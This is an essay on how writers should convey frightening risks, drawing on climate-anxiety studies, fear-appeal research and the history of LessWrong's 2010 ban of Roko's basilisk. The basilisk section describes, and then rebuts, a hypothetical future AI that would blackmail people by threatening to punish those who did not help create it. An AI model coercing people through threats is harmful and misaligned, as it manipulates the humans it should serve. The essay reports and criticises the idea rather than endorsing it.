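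In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil, Finland and the United States. According to *Hope and Fear*, a later paper on adolescents in California, 59 per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75 per cent found the future frightening, and 45 per cent said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. The last figure is alarming, but it rests on people's own judgment of what caused their difficulties. A student who sleeps badly because of exams, money and the climate may name the climate when a researcher asks about it. Because the survey took place only once, it can't show whether worry came before or after poor health. Distress was greater among people who thought their governments had responded badly and felt betrayed by them, according to *International Conference on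 Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action*.

*A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the relationship of eco‐emotions* (Rana, Morris and colleagues, 2026) pooled 37 studies of young adults, most of them university students. Eco-anxiety, or anxiety about environmental damage, correlated with depression at 0.29, with stress at 0.30 and with general anxiety at 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The largest of these correlations means that eco-anxiety and general anxiety share about 12 per cent of their variation. The link is real but moderate, and part of it may come from the questionnaires, because some climate-anxiety scales ask about symptoms such as sleeplessness that also count towards depression or general anxiety. *Assessing the Presence of Eco-Anxiety in the General Population* points out that researchers also disagree about what eco-anxiety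 is.

The correlation has at least three possible explanations. Worry about the climate may damage mental health, people in poor mental health may worry more about everything, or a personality trait such as neuroticism may lead to both. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to tell these explanations apart.

Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith (2025), in *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?*, studied this question in a group of British people whom researchers have followed since before birth. Reviewers approved the plan before the researchers analysed the data. At about 30, participants said how concerned they were about climate change, and one to two years later they completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being. On the depression scale, which runs from 0 to 30, the very concerned averaged 8.6, the somewhat concerned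 8.0 and those with little or no concern 8.3. Once the researchers allowed for earlier mental health, personality, income and family background, concern made practically no difference to any of the outcomes.

That is the best evidence available that ordinary concern about a global danger does not, on average, make people ill. But only about 420 of the 5,146 participants answered every question, so the researchers had to estimate the missing answers statistically, and they could not rule out effects smaller than about 1.5 points on the depression scale. They also warn that the result applies to concern and may not extend to severe climate anxiety. They cite a study of 11 European countries that found a small link between worry and later anxiety, but little in the United Kingdom.

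Helminen, Jokela and Elovainio (2026), in *Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress*, tested whether beliefs about climate change, such as whether it was too late to act, predicted later symptoms of distress, and whether symptoms predicted later beliefs. They used a survey of 34,318 people in the United Kingdom, who answered questions about both in 2012–2014 and again in 2018–2020. Beliefs explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in any later symptom, while symptoms explained between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent of the variation in later beliefs. Both effects are tiny, but distress looked somewhat more likely to precede the beliefs than to follow them. One of the paper's measures suggested the opposite. Helminen and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which anxious adolescents became more worried about the climate as young adults.

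Given these studies, an accurate article on a frightening subject is unlikely to noticeably harm the average reader. Like the REVEAL trial, the studies provide much less evidence about the rare reader who reacts very badly. If one person in 50 scored five points worse on the depression scale and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.1 points, far too little for the British study to detect. The questionnaires were also so far apart that they could miss a bad month like the LessWrong reader's if the person recovered before the next one.

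### Who seems most at risk

The clearest warning sign is existing anxiety. Anxious adolescents later worried more about the climate, the Effective Altruism Forum writer had a history of similar fears, and earlier anxiety or depression was associated with worse scores in the REVEAL trial. This means anxious people are likely to be in a bad state when they hear frightening news, but it doesn't prove that the news affects them more strongly, since they would probably have scored worse without it.

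People with psychotic experiences deserve particular care, though the evidence is indirect. In *Eco-Anxiety and Mental Health* (2025), eco-anxiety correlated only weakly (0.11) with the number of psychosis-like symptoms people reported, but more strongly (0.42) with how much those symptoms distressed them. Someone who already feels watched or controlled may find personal meaning in a story about an all-powerful machine, and Hudon and Pagé's cases show that AI can take that role in a delusion.

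Isolation recurs in the personal accounts. The Effective Altruism Forum writer couldn't talk to friends or family, and one of the psychotherapist's clients had a therapist who treated her fear as irrational, which made her more anxious. Isolation may make the fear worse, or isolated people may simply be more likely to turn to forums, where researchers can see them.

A sense of responsibility may also cause harm. Helminen and colleagues found that people who believed their own actions contributed to climate change were slightly more likely to lose sleep years later. The people most affected by their climate beliefs seemed to be those who thought citizens could influence political decisions. The researchers had expected it to be those who felt politically powerless, and they did not test whether the difference was more than chance. Writers on s-risks most hope to reach readers who take the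 problem seriously enough to act on it, and knowing about it may harm those readers more.

Youth is a less reliable sign of vulnerability than publicity about climate anxiety suggests. Hickman's team surveyed only people aged 16 to 25, so their results can't show that older people worry less. Some studies find more climate anxiety among the young. But *Prevalence of climate anxiety and its association with mental health*, a 2026 survey of 1,019 people in Iraq, found slightly more of it among those aged 42 to 72 than among younger adults, and no difference between men and women. A warning addressed only to teenagers would miss many readers who may need it.

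## What banning an idea did: Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the forum LessWrong, deleted a post there and banned discussion of the disturbing idea it described, to try to protect readers. People now call the idea Roko's basilisk, after the user who posted it, and it has since appeared in a webcomic, a television comedy and celebrity news. The episode is unusually well documented because people kept copies of the deleted texts and argued about them for years.

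### The argument and why it fails

The argument is wrong, and reading it puts nobody in danger. It is worth stating clearly because a vague account makes it sound more formidable than it is.

Roko combined two ideas that LessWrong's members often discussed. One was Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should pursue human goals in a way that leaves room for moral progress. The other came from decision theory, the study of rational choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, the most popular theory among academics, recommends defecting, because that pays more whatever the other player does. But someone playing against an exact copy of themselves knows that both will make the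 same choice, so cooperating is better. Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, takes such connections into account even when neither choice causes the other.

Roko applied this reasoning to threats. In the version on LessWrong's own wiki, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. A powerful AI with humanity's interests at heart would want people to build it as early as possible.
2. It could not change the past, but people in the past could try to predict what it would do.
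3. If they expected it to punish anyone who knew about existential risks and gave less than they could to reduce them, they might give more.
4. The AI would therefore have a reason to commit itself to punishing those people.
5. The threat would work best on people who had already thought about it, so they would be the likeliest targets.

The simplest objection is that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment. By the time it existed, everyone would already have decided how much to give, and punishing them would use up resources without changing the past. This objection is conclusive under causal decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded on Reddit in 2014 that it is less conclusive under decision theories like his own, because an agent that keeps its promises when it no longer has anything to gain might also carry out its threats.

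Even on those theories, the threat would need knowledge that no human has. Two copies can cooperate because each knows exactly how the other decides. In the example on LessWrong's wiki, Alice has reason to worry about Bob, a program that does not exist yet, only because she has read its complete source code. Nobody has the source code of the AI in Roko's argument, so people can only guess what it would do, and it could benefit from their fear without ever punishing anyone. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, could set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

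An AI also has no motive to threaten someone who ignores all such threats, and anyone can adopt that policy without studying decision theory. Researchers have not yet proved formally how an ideal agent should resist blackmail. That gap matters to people who design AI systems, but an ordinary reader doesn't need a proof to ignore a threat.

There are also simpler objections. An AI that shared human values would not torture people for giving too little to charity, and it is just as easy to imagine an AI that punishes people for giving in. In 2020 Roko himself compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God in case he punishes unbelievers. That argument has a similar problem, because a different god might punish people for believing. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, which is often hostile to LessWrong, lists about a dozen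 assumptions behind the basilisk. The details that make the story gripping also make it less likely, because all of these assumptions would have to be true.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasoned this way, and he did not want anyone to obey one. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates instead of more donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. Most other commenters rejected his argument altogether.

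### How a deleted post became famous

Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk* dates the post to 23 July 2010. Yudkowsky replied the next day, according to the references in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a journal article that discusses the idea as a form of implicit religion. He called Roko an idiot and, in capital letters, told people not to think in detail about AIs that might blackmail them. He said he was banning the post because it might give people "horrible nightmares" and might give a future AI a motive to carry out its threats, though he doubted that anyone knew enough to create such a motive.

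Within four hours he had deleted the post and all its comments. For years afterwards, moderators removed new mentions, and some pages filled up with the words "comment deleted". The deleted discussions consisted largely of counterarguments, so a worried reader could find out that the idea was forbidden but not why it was wrong.

The ban probably also made the idea look more credible. People reasonably treat an expert's alarm as evidence of danger, and few could have checked the decision theory for themselves. One LessWrong user later guessed that fewer than ten people who knew about the basilisk believed in it, but that more avoided it just in case because of Yudkowsky's reaction.

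Some members fought back. One had vowed to increase the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.0001 per cent whenever a moderator censored something, and in *How to lose 100 karma in 6 hours* that user announced having done so 20 minutes after Yudkowsky removed a post. According to RationalWiki, the user emailed right-wing bloggers, hoping to encourage harmful regulation. Yudkowsky didn't give in, and he also advised people not to give in to blackmail by an AI.

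While LessWrong's members couldn't explain the idea, outsiders explained it. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous RationalWiki editor wrote that LessWrong's leading members thought that merely knowing the idea made it more likely to come true, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. RationalWiki remained the main source on the episode for several years, and its editors at first thought that Roko wanted to promote Yudkowsky's AI project. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post from 2015, traces this mistake into the press. Business Insider told readers that the moral was to help the robots, the opposite of Roko's conclusion.

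The story reached a much larger audience in 2014. In June someone posted a passage from RationalWiki on the discussion site MetaFilter under the title *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*. In July the magazine Slate ran an article by David Auerbach, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which claimed that at least some LessWrong members believed everything the argument required. In November the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk. According to LessWrong's wiki, none of the outlets that made claims like Slate's cited any evidence except the ban.

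In 2016, a survey of people connected with LessWrong asked whether Roko's argument was correct. Of the 1,469 who answered, only 75 (5 per cent) thought that it was, and eight of those had said that they didn't know what the argument was. Another 23 per cent accepted the reasoning but thought that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 72 per cent rejected it. When asked where they had read the argument, 323 people chose Roko's own post and 314 chose RationalWiki, so a critical outside site had reached almost as many of LessWrong's own readers as the original.

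LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015. By then Yudkowsky had called deleting the post "a huge mistake." He wrote in 2014 that he had yelled at Roko out of shock that anyone who believed they had discovered a harmful idea would put it straight on the public internet. He had thought Roko's scenario was obviously wrong but worried that some variant might work. He believed that reading about any variant would benefit nobody, so he saw no reason to keep the post. He also regretted not making clear that his anger did not mean he agreed with Roko.

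This account mostly fits the 2010 texts. Yudkowsky's first comment does express doubt that the danger was real, but the notice he left when he deleted the post describes the issues in it as "hopefully" untrue, which sounds less confident than "obviously wrong". He wrote the account after four years of ridicule, when he had good reason to play down his fear. Whatever he privately believed, readers in 2010 had only his angry comment and the notice to go on, and it was natural to conclude that he found the idea frightening.

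The idea now spreads without help from LessWrong. When the musician Grimes and Elon Musk became a couple, reporters explained that the basilisk had brought them together. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* reports that Yudkowsky considered it an information hazard. Because that term refers to true information, readers could easily conclude that he thought Roko was right. In the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer decides to work on a new AI because he is afraid of being punished if he doesn't. An undated web page, *What is Roko's Basilisk*, expands a message, limited to 2,000 characters, that people copy and paste on Discord and other social media. The page opens with a warning sign and an instruction to read it. In this form the idea can reach someone who has never heard of decision theory and has nobody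 to ask about it.

Critics also still use the episode against Yudkowsky. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post about his 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the basilisk and the ban as examples of the "crazy" it finds beneath worries about superintelligence. Its author admits that some people with those worries reject every version of the basilisk. The book's argument that superhuman AI could kill everyone does not depend on the basilisk, but more than 15 years later the ban still damages Yudkowsky's credibility when he makes that argument.

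### Who had the nightmares

Many accounts of the ban include the claim that the basilisk caused psychological harm. The claim changed a good deal as people repeated it.

| Date | Who made the claim | What they claimed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Roko, in his post | One anonymous person had "terrible nightmares" |
| July 2010 | Yudkowsky, when he deleted the post | "Actual psychological damage to at least some readers" |
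| By June 2014 | RationalWiki's editors | Some people familiar with LessWrong's ideas had suffered "serious psychological distress" |
| By 2021 | A press article | Several users had nightmares and came to the point of breakdown |
| By 2021 | Wikipedia's article on LessWrong | Some readers had nervous breakdowns |

The anonymous person whose nightmares Roko described worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yudkowsky's research organisation. The post cannot have caused the nightmares, because Roko described them in it. In 2021 the person said, through another LessWrong member, that they had at times felt anxious about blackmail by future AIs and related ideas, but not about the basilisk in particular. They did not consider any of it a nervous breakdown, and they thought an observer would have noticed little out of the ordinary. The anxiety had faded about a decade earlier.

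Yudkowsky, not journalists, changed the account from one person to several. In his notice, he didn't give a number or explain how he knew. He may have received private messages or relied on the comments under the post. According to RationalWiki, some commenters complained that reading it had put them in danger. There is less evidence for the breakdowns. A LessWrong member checked the three sources Wikipedia cited for them and found that one didn't mention breakdowns and another called them a rumour.

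RationalWiki's editors wrote their article partly because frightened LessWrong readers kept emailing them for help with an idea they couldn't discuss on the forum. The editor who started the article later reported that the emails stopped once it was online. This suggests that an open explanation helped, although readers may have asked for help elsewhere. Roko himself left LessWrong, deleted everything he had written there, and wrote some months later that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

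Other members doubted that the harm was widespread. LessWrong's wiki quotes the user Gwern, who thought only a few members took the basilisk very seriously and found it funny that people who spoke confidently about its victims didn't know any. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "nobody has actually been bitten by it", but he meant that no AI had a motive to hurt anyone, not that the idea had upset no one.

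The 2016 survey comes closest to a measurement. Of 1,606 people who answered a question about anxiety, 142 (9 per cent) had felt some about the basilisk, and another 189 (12 per cent) had too but said they worried about everything. These figures include people who felt only a moment's anxiety. Respondents gave the longest time they had spent worrying about it in a separate question.

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share of 1,518 answers |
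|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47% |
| A few seconds to an hour | 711 | 47% |
| A day to a week | 80 | 5% |
| A month or longer | 13 | 1% |

The answers to the two questions don't fit together well, since 79 per cent denied ever feeling anxious but only 47 per cent said they had never worried. Some people probably counted time spent thinking about the puzzle as worry. Participants also chose to take part, a few may have been joking, and anyone who had left the community in distress was unlikely to be among them. With those reservations, the survey fits the Alzheimer's and climate studies, in that most people were barely affected. The survey's organiser also found that people with anxiety disorders, especially those with obsessive-compulsive disorder, were much more likely to have felt anxious about the basilisk.

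### Four ways to respond

Yudkowsky could have ignored the post, rebutted it, arranged for its quiet removal or banned the subject in public.

Ignoring Roko's post would probably have worked. Bostrom wrote of information hazards that in many cases "the best response is no response", a line LessWrong's wiki quotes in its discussion of the ban. According to RationalWiki, members often posted far-fetched extensions of the site's ideas, which others voted down and forgot. Roko's post was so full of jargon that a casual visitor could hardly have followed it. A moderator who stays silent does not help a reader who is already frightened, but here commenters were raising objections without him.

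A calm rebuttal would have been better for those frightened readers. Yudkowsky worried that explaining the flaw in a dangerous idea might help someone repair it, so even in 2014 he kept some of his objections to himself. That precaution makes sense for a faulty weapon design, but with the basilisk it left anxious people without the objections they needed, and years of open discussion have only made people more sceptical of the idea. A rebuttal can't help everyone, though, because some of the people who became distressed already knew the idea was silly. RationalWiki advises them to spend time with people outside the forum and to consider a therapist, who will have experience with fears that a client recognises as unreasonable. More counterarguments are unlikely to help them as much.

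Quiet removal would have made the most sense before many people had read the post. Yudkowsky could have written to Roko privately, explained his concern and asked him to take it down. Roko might well have agreed, given how much he came to regret the ideas behind it. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* similarly argues that Yudkowsky should not have scolded Roko in public if the argument seemed likely to have a dangerous variant, and that there was no good reason to keep the ban once that seemed unlikely.

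Moderators can also remove posts without telling anyone, and this sometimes works for a long time. A commenter on the same LessWrong post recalled that a bot on one of Reddit's technology forums had deleted everything about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. But readers who found out would have been right to feel deceived, and would have had less reason to trust the moderators about anything else. A private request to the author avoids most of this problem.

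A public ban was the weakest option. A friend of Roko's, who believed that reading the post did most people more harm than good, acknowledged within months that deleting it had led more people to read it. This is uncertain, because nobody knows how many would have read it otherwise, and a story about a vengeful machine might have spread anyway. LessWrong's wiki also describes the case as isolated and unusual. It can't show how often bans backfire, because people rarely hear about the ones that succeed.

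The ban's effect on worried readers is clearer, because deleting the discussion also deleted the rebuttals. Any forum that bans an argument for its readers' peace of mind will face the same problem unless it gives them an explanation elsewhere. Anyone can retell the basilisk from memory in a few sentences, and frightened readers need to see what is wrong with it. A ban on publishing a pathogen's genetic sequence, Bostrom's example of a technical hazard, is easier to defend, because few people can work out such a sequence and almost nobody needs it for reassurance.

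## How much fear to use: lessons from climate communication

Yudkowsky's angry reply to Roko scared people about an idea that deserved little fear. Writers on s-risks have a harder problem, because their subject does deserve some concern. A calm account may leave readers indifferent, and an alarming one may drive them away or keep them awake. Health campaigners have studied how much fear to use since the 1950s, and climate campaigners still argue about it. No comparable research exists on s-risks, so the experience of health and climate campaigners is the best guide, although climate change differs from s-risks in important ways.

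### Two reactions to a frightening message

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. By the early 1990s, experiments had shown that fear appeals often worked but sometimes backfired, and no theory explained both results. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model to explain them in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). In *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), Witte applied the model to warnings about environmental and technological dangers.

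According to Witte, people who read a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them personally. If it seems trivial or unlikely to affect them, they lose interest and the message has no effect.

If the threat seems serious, people go on to judge what Witte calls efficacy, which is whether the recommended response works and whether they could carry it out. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will probably start using it, which is an example of "danger control". Someone who thinks it is already too late for sunscreen can't reduce the danger, so they reduce the fear instead. They may refuse to think about skin cancer, decide that the warning exaggerates, or get angry with whoever seems to be manipulating them. Witte calls this "fear control", and people doing this are less likely to do anything about the danger.

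How strongly people react depends on the threat they perceive, and whether they act or defend themselves depends on efficacy. This explains how more fear can help at first and then do harm. A person with moderate confidence in a remedy becomes more willing to use it as the threat grows, until, at a critical point, the threat seems too great for the remedy and they give up.

Witte also proposed a way to find out which side of the critical point an audience is on. Researchers ask people about threat and efficacy, put the answers on a common scale, and subtract threat from efficacy. In a simplified example, one person scores 22 for threat and 7 for efficacy, and the result of −15 predicts fear control. Another person scores 22 for threat and 23 for efficacy, and the result of +1 predicts action. The first person needs to hear about remedies rather than more detail about the danger. Two small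 trials with students who read a message about AIDS gave the method some support, but Witte considered them only preliminary.

Two cases show how officials can misjudge an audience. In 1988 American officials advised 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was simple and cheap, but few people took it because they assumed their own homes were safe. After the Chernobyl disaster, European governments made the opposite mistake by trying to calm people who were already worried. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11 per cent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

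### How well fear appeals work

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the main test of these ideas. This meta-analysis statistically combined experiments from 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw something less frightening, and averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The table gives the results as *d*, the gap between the two groups in standard deviations.

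| Comparison | Samples | Average effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Message includes an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Message has no efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Message recommends a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Message recommends a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
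| Message concerns the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | 21 | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

An effect of 0.29 means that the average person who saw a fear appeal was more persuaded than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

Messages that told people what they could do had about twice the effect of messages that didn't, as Witte's model predicts. But messages without such advice still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Fear appeals did sometimes backfire in single experiments. In one from 1990, a frightening message without efficacy information made people less willing to follow the advice (−0.55), while the same kind of message with that information made them more willing (0.64). Each figure comes from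 only 42 people.

The comparison of high and moderate fear is the most useful one for deciding on tone. Highly frightening messages had no measurable benefit over moderately frightening ones. The interval is wide, so extra fear might still help or hurt a little.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared messages that stressed only how severe a threat was with messages that also told people they were personally at risk. Messages about severity alone improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour might have been zero (−0.08 to 0.42). Messages that stressed both clearly changed behaviour (0.24 to 0.63).

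Each experiment randomly assigned people to messages, but the choice to include efficacy statements was not random, so the experiments that included them may differ from the rest in other ways. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a check of whether people felt afraid. The outcomes measure only persuasion, so a reader who took the advice but lost sleep over it for a week would count as a success.

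Many researchers still doubt that fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which Gerjo Kok and colleagues hold that fear appeals work only in very rare cases because they provoke defensive reactions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as working. Attitudes are easier to change than behaviour, and researchers measure them far more often. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that experiment, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

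### Climate messages with and without a way out

Much of the case against frightening climate messages comes from two older papers. In *Fear Won't Do It*, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) studied how people responded to pictures and familiar symbols of climate change. They concluded that frightening images attract attention but generally don't make people feel personally involved, and that images linked to everyday concerns do better. Other scholars have cited the paper more than 1,200 times. It is good evidence that people can notice a picture without feeling involved, but it doesn't show what they do afterwards.

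In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested a more specific idea. Many people believe that the world is basically just and orderly, and when a looming catastrophe threatens that belief, they can protect it by doubting the catastrophe.

In their first experiment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Global warming warnings can backfire*, they measured students' belief in a just world and scepticism about global warming, then had them read one of two news articles. One ended with apocalyptic consequences and the other with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions. According to Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows*, the gloomy ending made readers more sceptical, especially those who believed strongly in a just world. The hopeful ending made those strong believers less sceptical.

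In their second experiment, Feinberg and Willer asked 45 people recruited online to unscramble sentences. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest unscrambled sentences in which justice often fails, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. Feinberg and Willer concluded that both experiments supported their explanation, but only the first compared a gloomy message with a hopeful one, because the second varied people's belief in justice.

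Both articles in the first experiment warned of global warming and differed in whether they offered a way out, so the experiment does not show that fear itself backfires, as campaigners often claim. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) describes the original finding in the same terms. Among people who believed strongly in a just world, dire messages raised scepticism when they made the problem seem unsolvable and lowered it when they made the problem seem solvable. That is close to what Witte would predict. Willer and Feinberg, who made the original finding, both worked on the 2021 plan, which proposed to repeat the experiments with 6,860 people because the original samples were too small. The original finding is therefore weak evidence for a rule about tone.

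### One gloomy message, four outcomes

A much larger experiment produced results that each side of the dispute could cite. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises chosen by experts or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One exercise aimed to provoke negative emotions with "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change.

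Afterwards the researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share information on social media. In a final test that required effort, participants could search pages of numbers for particular combinations. For each page a participant finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

The gloomy messages raised by 12.1 per cent people's willingness to share a practical fact about how much eating less meat and dairy cuts emissions. This was the largest increase from any exercise, and it held even among sceptics. But people who saw the messages planted fewer trees than the control group. The messages also reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.

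The drop in tree planting does not show as clearly as it seems to that gloomy messages stop people from acting, because three other exercises also reduced tree planting. One of them, writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future, raised support for climate policy more than any other exercise. The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five exercises increased tree planting, and the gloomy messages were not among them. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that some exercises may have made planting trees seem futile against such a huge problem, but they did not test this.

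Writers have reason to doubt their instincts about tone. In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict how the exercises would affect Americans. Neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than simple statistical rules did, such as assuming that none of the exercises would work.

### Newer experiments on hope and efficacy

Tree planting is an individual act, but many campaigners care more about political pressure. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, therefore tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and recorded actions such as signing petitions, writing to elected representatives and donating money. The most consistently effective message described successful climate campaigns and said that taking part would make people happier and bring them closer to others. It raised public advocacy, such as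 joining a group's mailing list or promising to attend a march, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy by 6 points.

Another message combined frightening predictions with the injustice of climate change and the possibility of solving it. It did less well, even though it included the efficacy information that Witte recommends. Follow-up experiments suggested that confidence in collective action and positive emotion worked better together than either did alone. The frightening message also included an argument about fairness, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to fear.

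Information about danger was useful in another part of the same experiment, where one message corrected mistakes about what climate change costs households. It also asked people which effect would disrupt their own lives most and what they might do about it. This message produced the largest rise in promises to fly less and eat less beef, at 6 points. It is unclear whether any of these effects lasted, because only a quarter of participants answered a follow-up survey two weeks later.

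Another study from the same year was less encouraging. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first repeated experiments on three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they persuaded anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations. Goldwert and colleagues did increase donations, with a message about keeping America's landscapes pure. Short messages can therefore sometimes increase donations, but writers should not count on this effect.

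Making people feel responsible is no substitute for efficacy. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) compared many strategies and found that one widely promoted by environmental agencies, telling people the size of their own carbon footprint, did not change behaviour.

### The dispute over doom

Critics of doom messages believe such messages exhaust people. *Fear* (2020), a book chapter hosted by Australia's Climate Council, warns that dwelling on the worst scenario can cause "apocalypse fatigue" even in readers who already care. Its author nevertheless keeps David Wallace-Wells's book of such scenarios on the shelf as a reminder of what is at stake, and admits that scientists' academic language often hides how serious their findings are. Softening those findings further would also mislead readers.

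Defenders of fear appeals think that critics have blamed fear for the faults of messages that offered no solution. The meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues supports this view, and so does a climate experiment by Spence and Pidgeon. In the experiment, people received the same kind of information about climate change, framed as either what society could gain by acting or what it could lose by failing to act. The gain version produced more positive attitudes towards cutting emissions. But it also made people less afraid, and they remembered less of the information. Both effects reduced its advantage, so some fear apparently helped the loss version.

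Defenders of fear also point out that worried people tend to act more. Goldwert and colleagues cite research linking psychological distress to collective climate action. This is a reason to doubt that worry paralyses people, but it doesn't show that worrying someone will make them an activist. People who join campaigns may become more worried because of what they learn there. Long-held worry also differs from the sudden fear caused by a single video.

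A third group doubts that communicators should try to evoke a particular emotion. Rode and Ditto (2021) describe the argument that people's feelings about climate change vary too much for this to work. McQueen (2018) notes that other critics object on principle, calling appeals to fear fear-mongering and considering them incompatible with democratic values. That objection would stand even if experiments showed that fear worked, because citizens can reasonably resent an expert who tries to frighten them into agreement.

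Supporters and critics of frightening messages are often talking about different things. Such messages attract attention, and on average they persuade people a little, especially when they also tell people what they can do. The evidence that they paralyse people is strongest for messages that leave readers without hope, but even that evidence comes mostly from small studies and theory.

The belief that it is too late to act is the extreme case. In Witte's account it leads straight to fear control, because people who hold it think no response can work. *Psychological Adaptation to the Threats and Stresses*, a paper about coping with severe warming, distinguishes people who suppress both the facts and their feelings from people who admit some of each in a distorted form. It recommends accepting both and then acting on them. Despair fits the second description well, because it can turn "some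 harm is now unavoidable" into "nothing we do matters", which doesn't follow. Messages may not be the main cause, though, since Helminen and colleagues found some sign that distress comes before the belief that it is too late. A hopeless article may therefore confirm what an unhappy reader already suspects, and a more hopeful one may not cheer them up.

### What carries over to s-risks

Witte used research on how the public perceives risks to predict which dangers provoke fear control. People dread some risks because they seem catastrophic and uncontrollable. Other risks seem unknown because they are new, invisible and slow to cause harm. Witte expected fear control to be most likely when people both dread a danger and don't understand it, as with radioactive waste and fallout from nuclear weapons. S-risks have all these features, so the model predicts that many people who take a frightening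 account of them seriously will avoid the subject, dismiss it as exaggerated or turn against the writer.

Most readers, however, may never get that far. An s-risk would probably happen in the distant future to beings who do not yet exist, so readers have little reason to feel personally at risk and may be as unconcerned as householders were about radon. An honest message about s-risks will stress severity without personal danger, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages of this type had no reliable effect on behaviour. Writers could get a stronger reaction by hinting that readers themselves might be among the victims, but nothing in the research on s-risks justifies presenting that as likely, and that possibility is what terrified the anonymous LessWrong reader.

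S-risk communication differs most from climate communication in the efficacy it can offer readers, because researchers can't yet tell an ordinary person which action would reduce the risk, or by how much. Climate scientists agree on what causes warming, and campaigners can ask people to vote, donate, protest or fly less. The message that worked best in Goldwert and colleagues' study named a movement that had helped to pass a law, and s-risk researchers have no such victory to describe. Cheerful language won't fix this, and if researchers invented a remedy, they would lose credibility once readers saw through it.

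This is another reason to choose readers who can do something. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for people who work on existential risk, calls "inform people about AI risk" too vague a goal because it names no audience or action. It also warns against moralising to people who can't act, for example in a vaccination campaign aimed at people who can't afford the vaccine. Facts about s-risks that interest a game theorist looking for a research topic might be unbearable to a night-shift worker scrolling on a phone.

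Fear control may even be the sensible response for that night-shift worker. Witte treats it as a failure because someone who refuses to think about skin cancer could have bought sunscreen. A reader who can do nothing about s-risks loses very little by deciding to stop thinking about them. Writers who want to inform the public should make it easy to stop, and shouldn't suggest that caring people would stay worried.

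The climate experiments also measured success by outcomes that matter to campaigners, such as sharing. More sharing was a benefit when people passed on advice about food, but it may be a drawback for a gloomy s-risk video. None of the large experiments measured whether participants slept badly afterwards. Researchers have begun to test messages about AI directly, and their results should eventually be a better guide.

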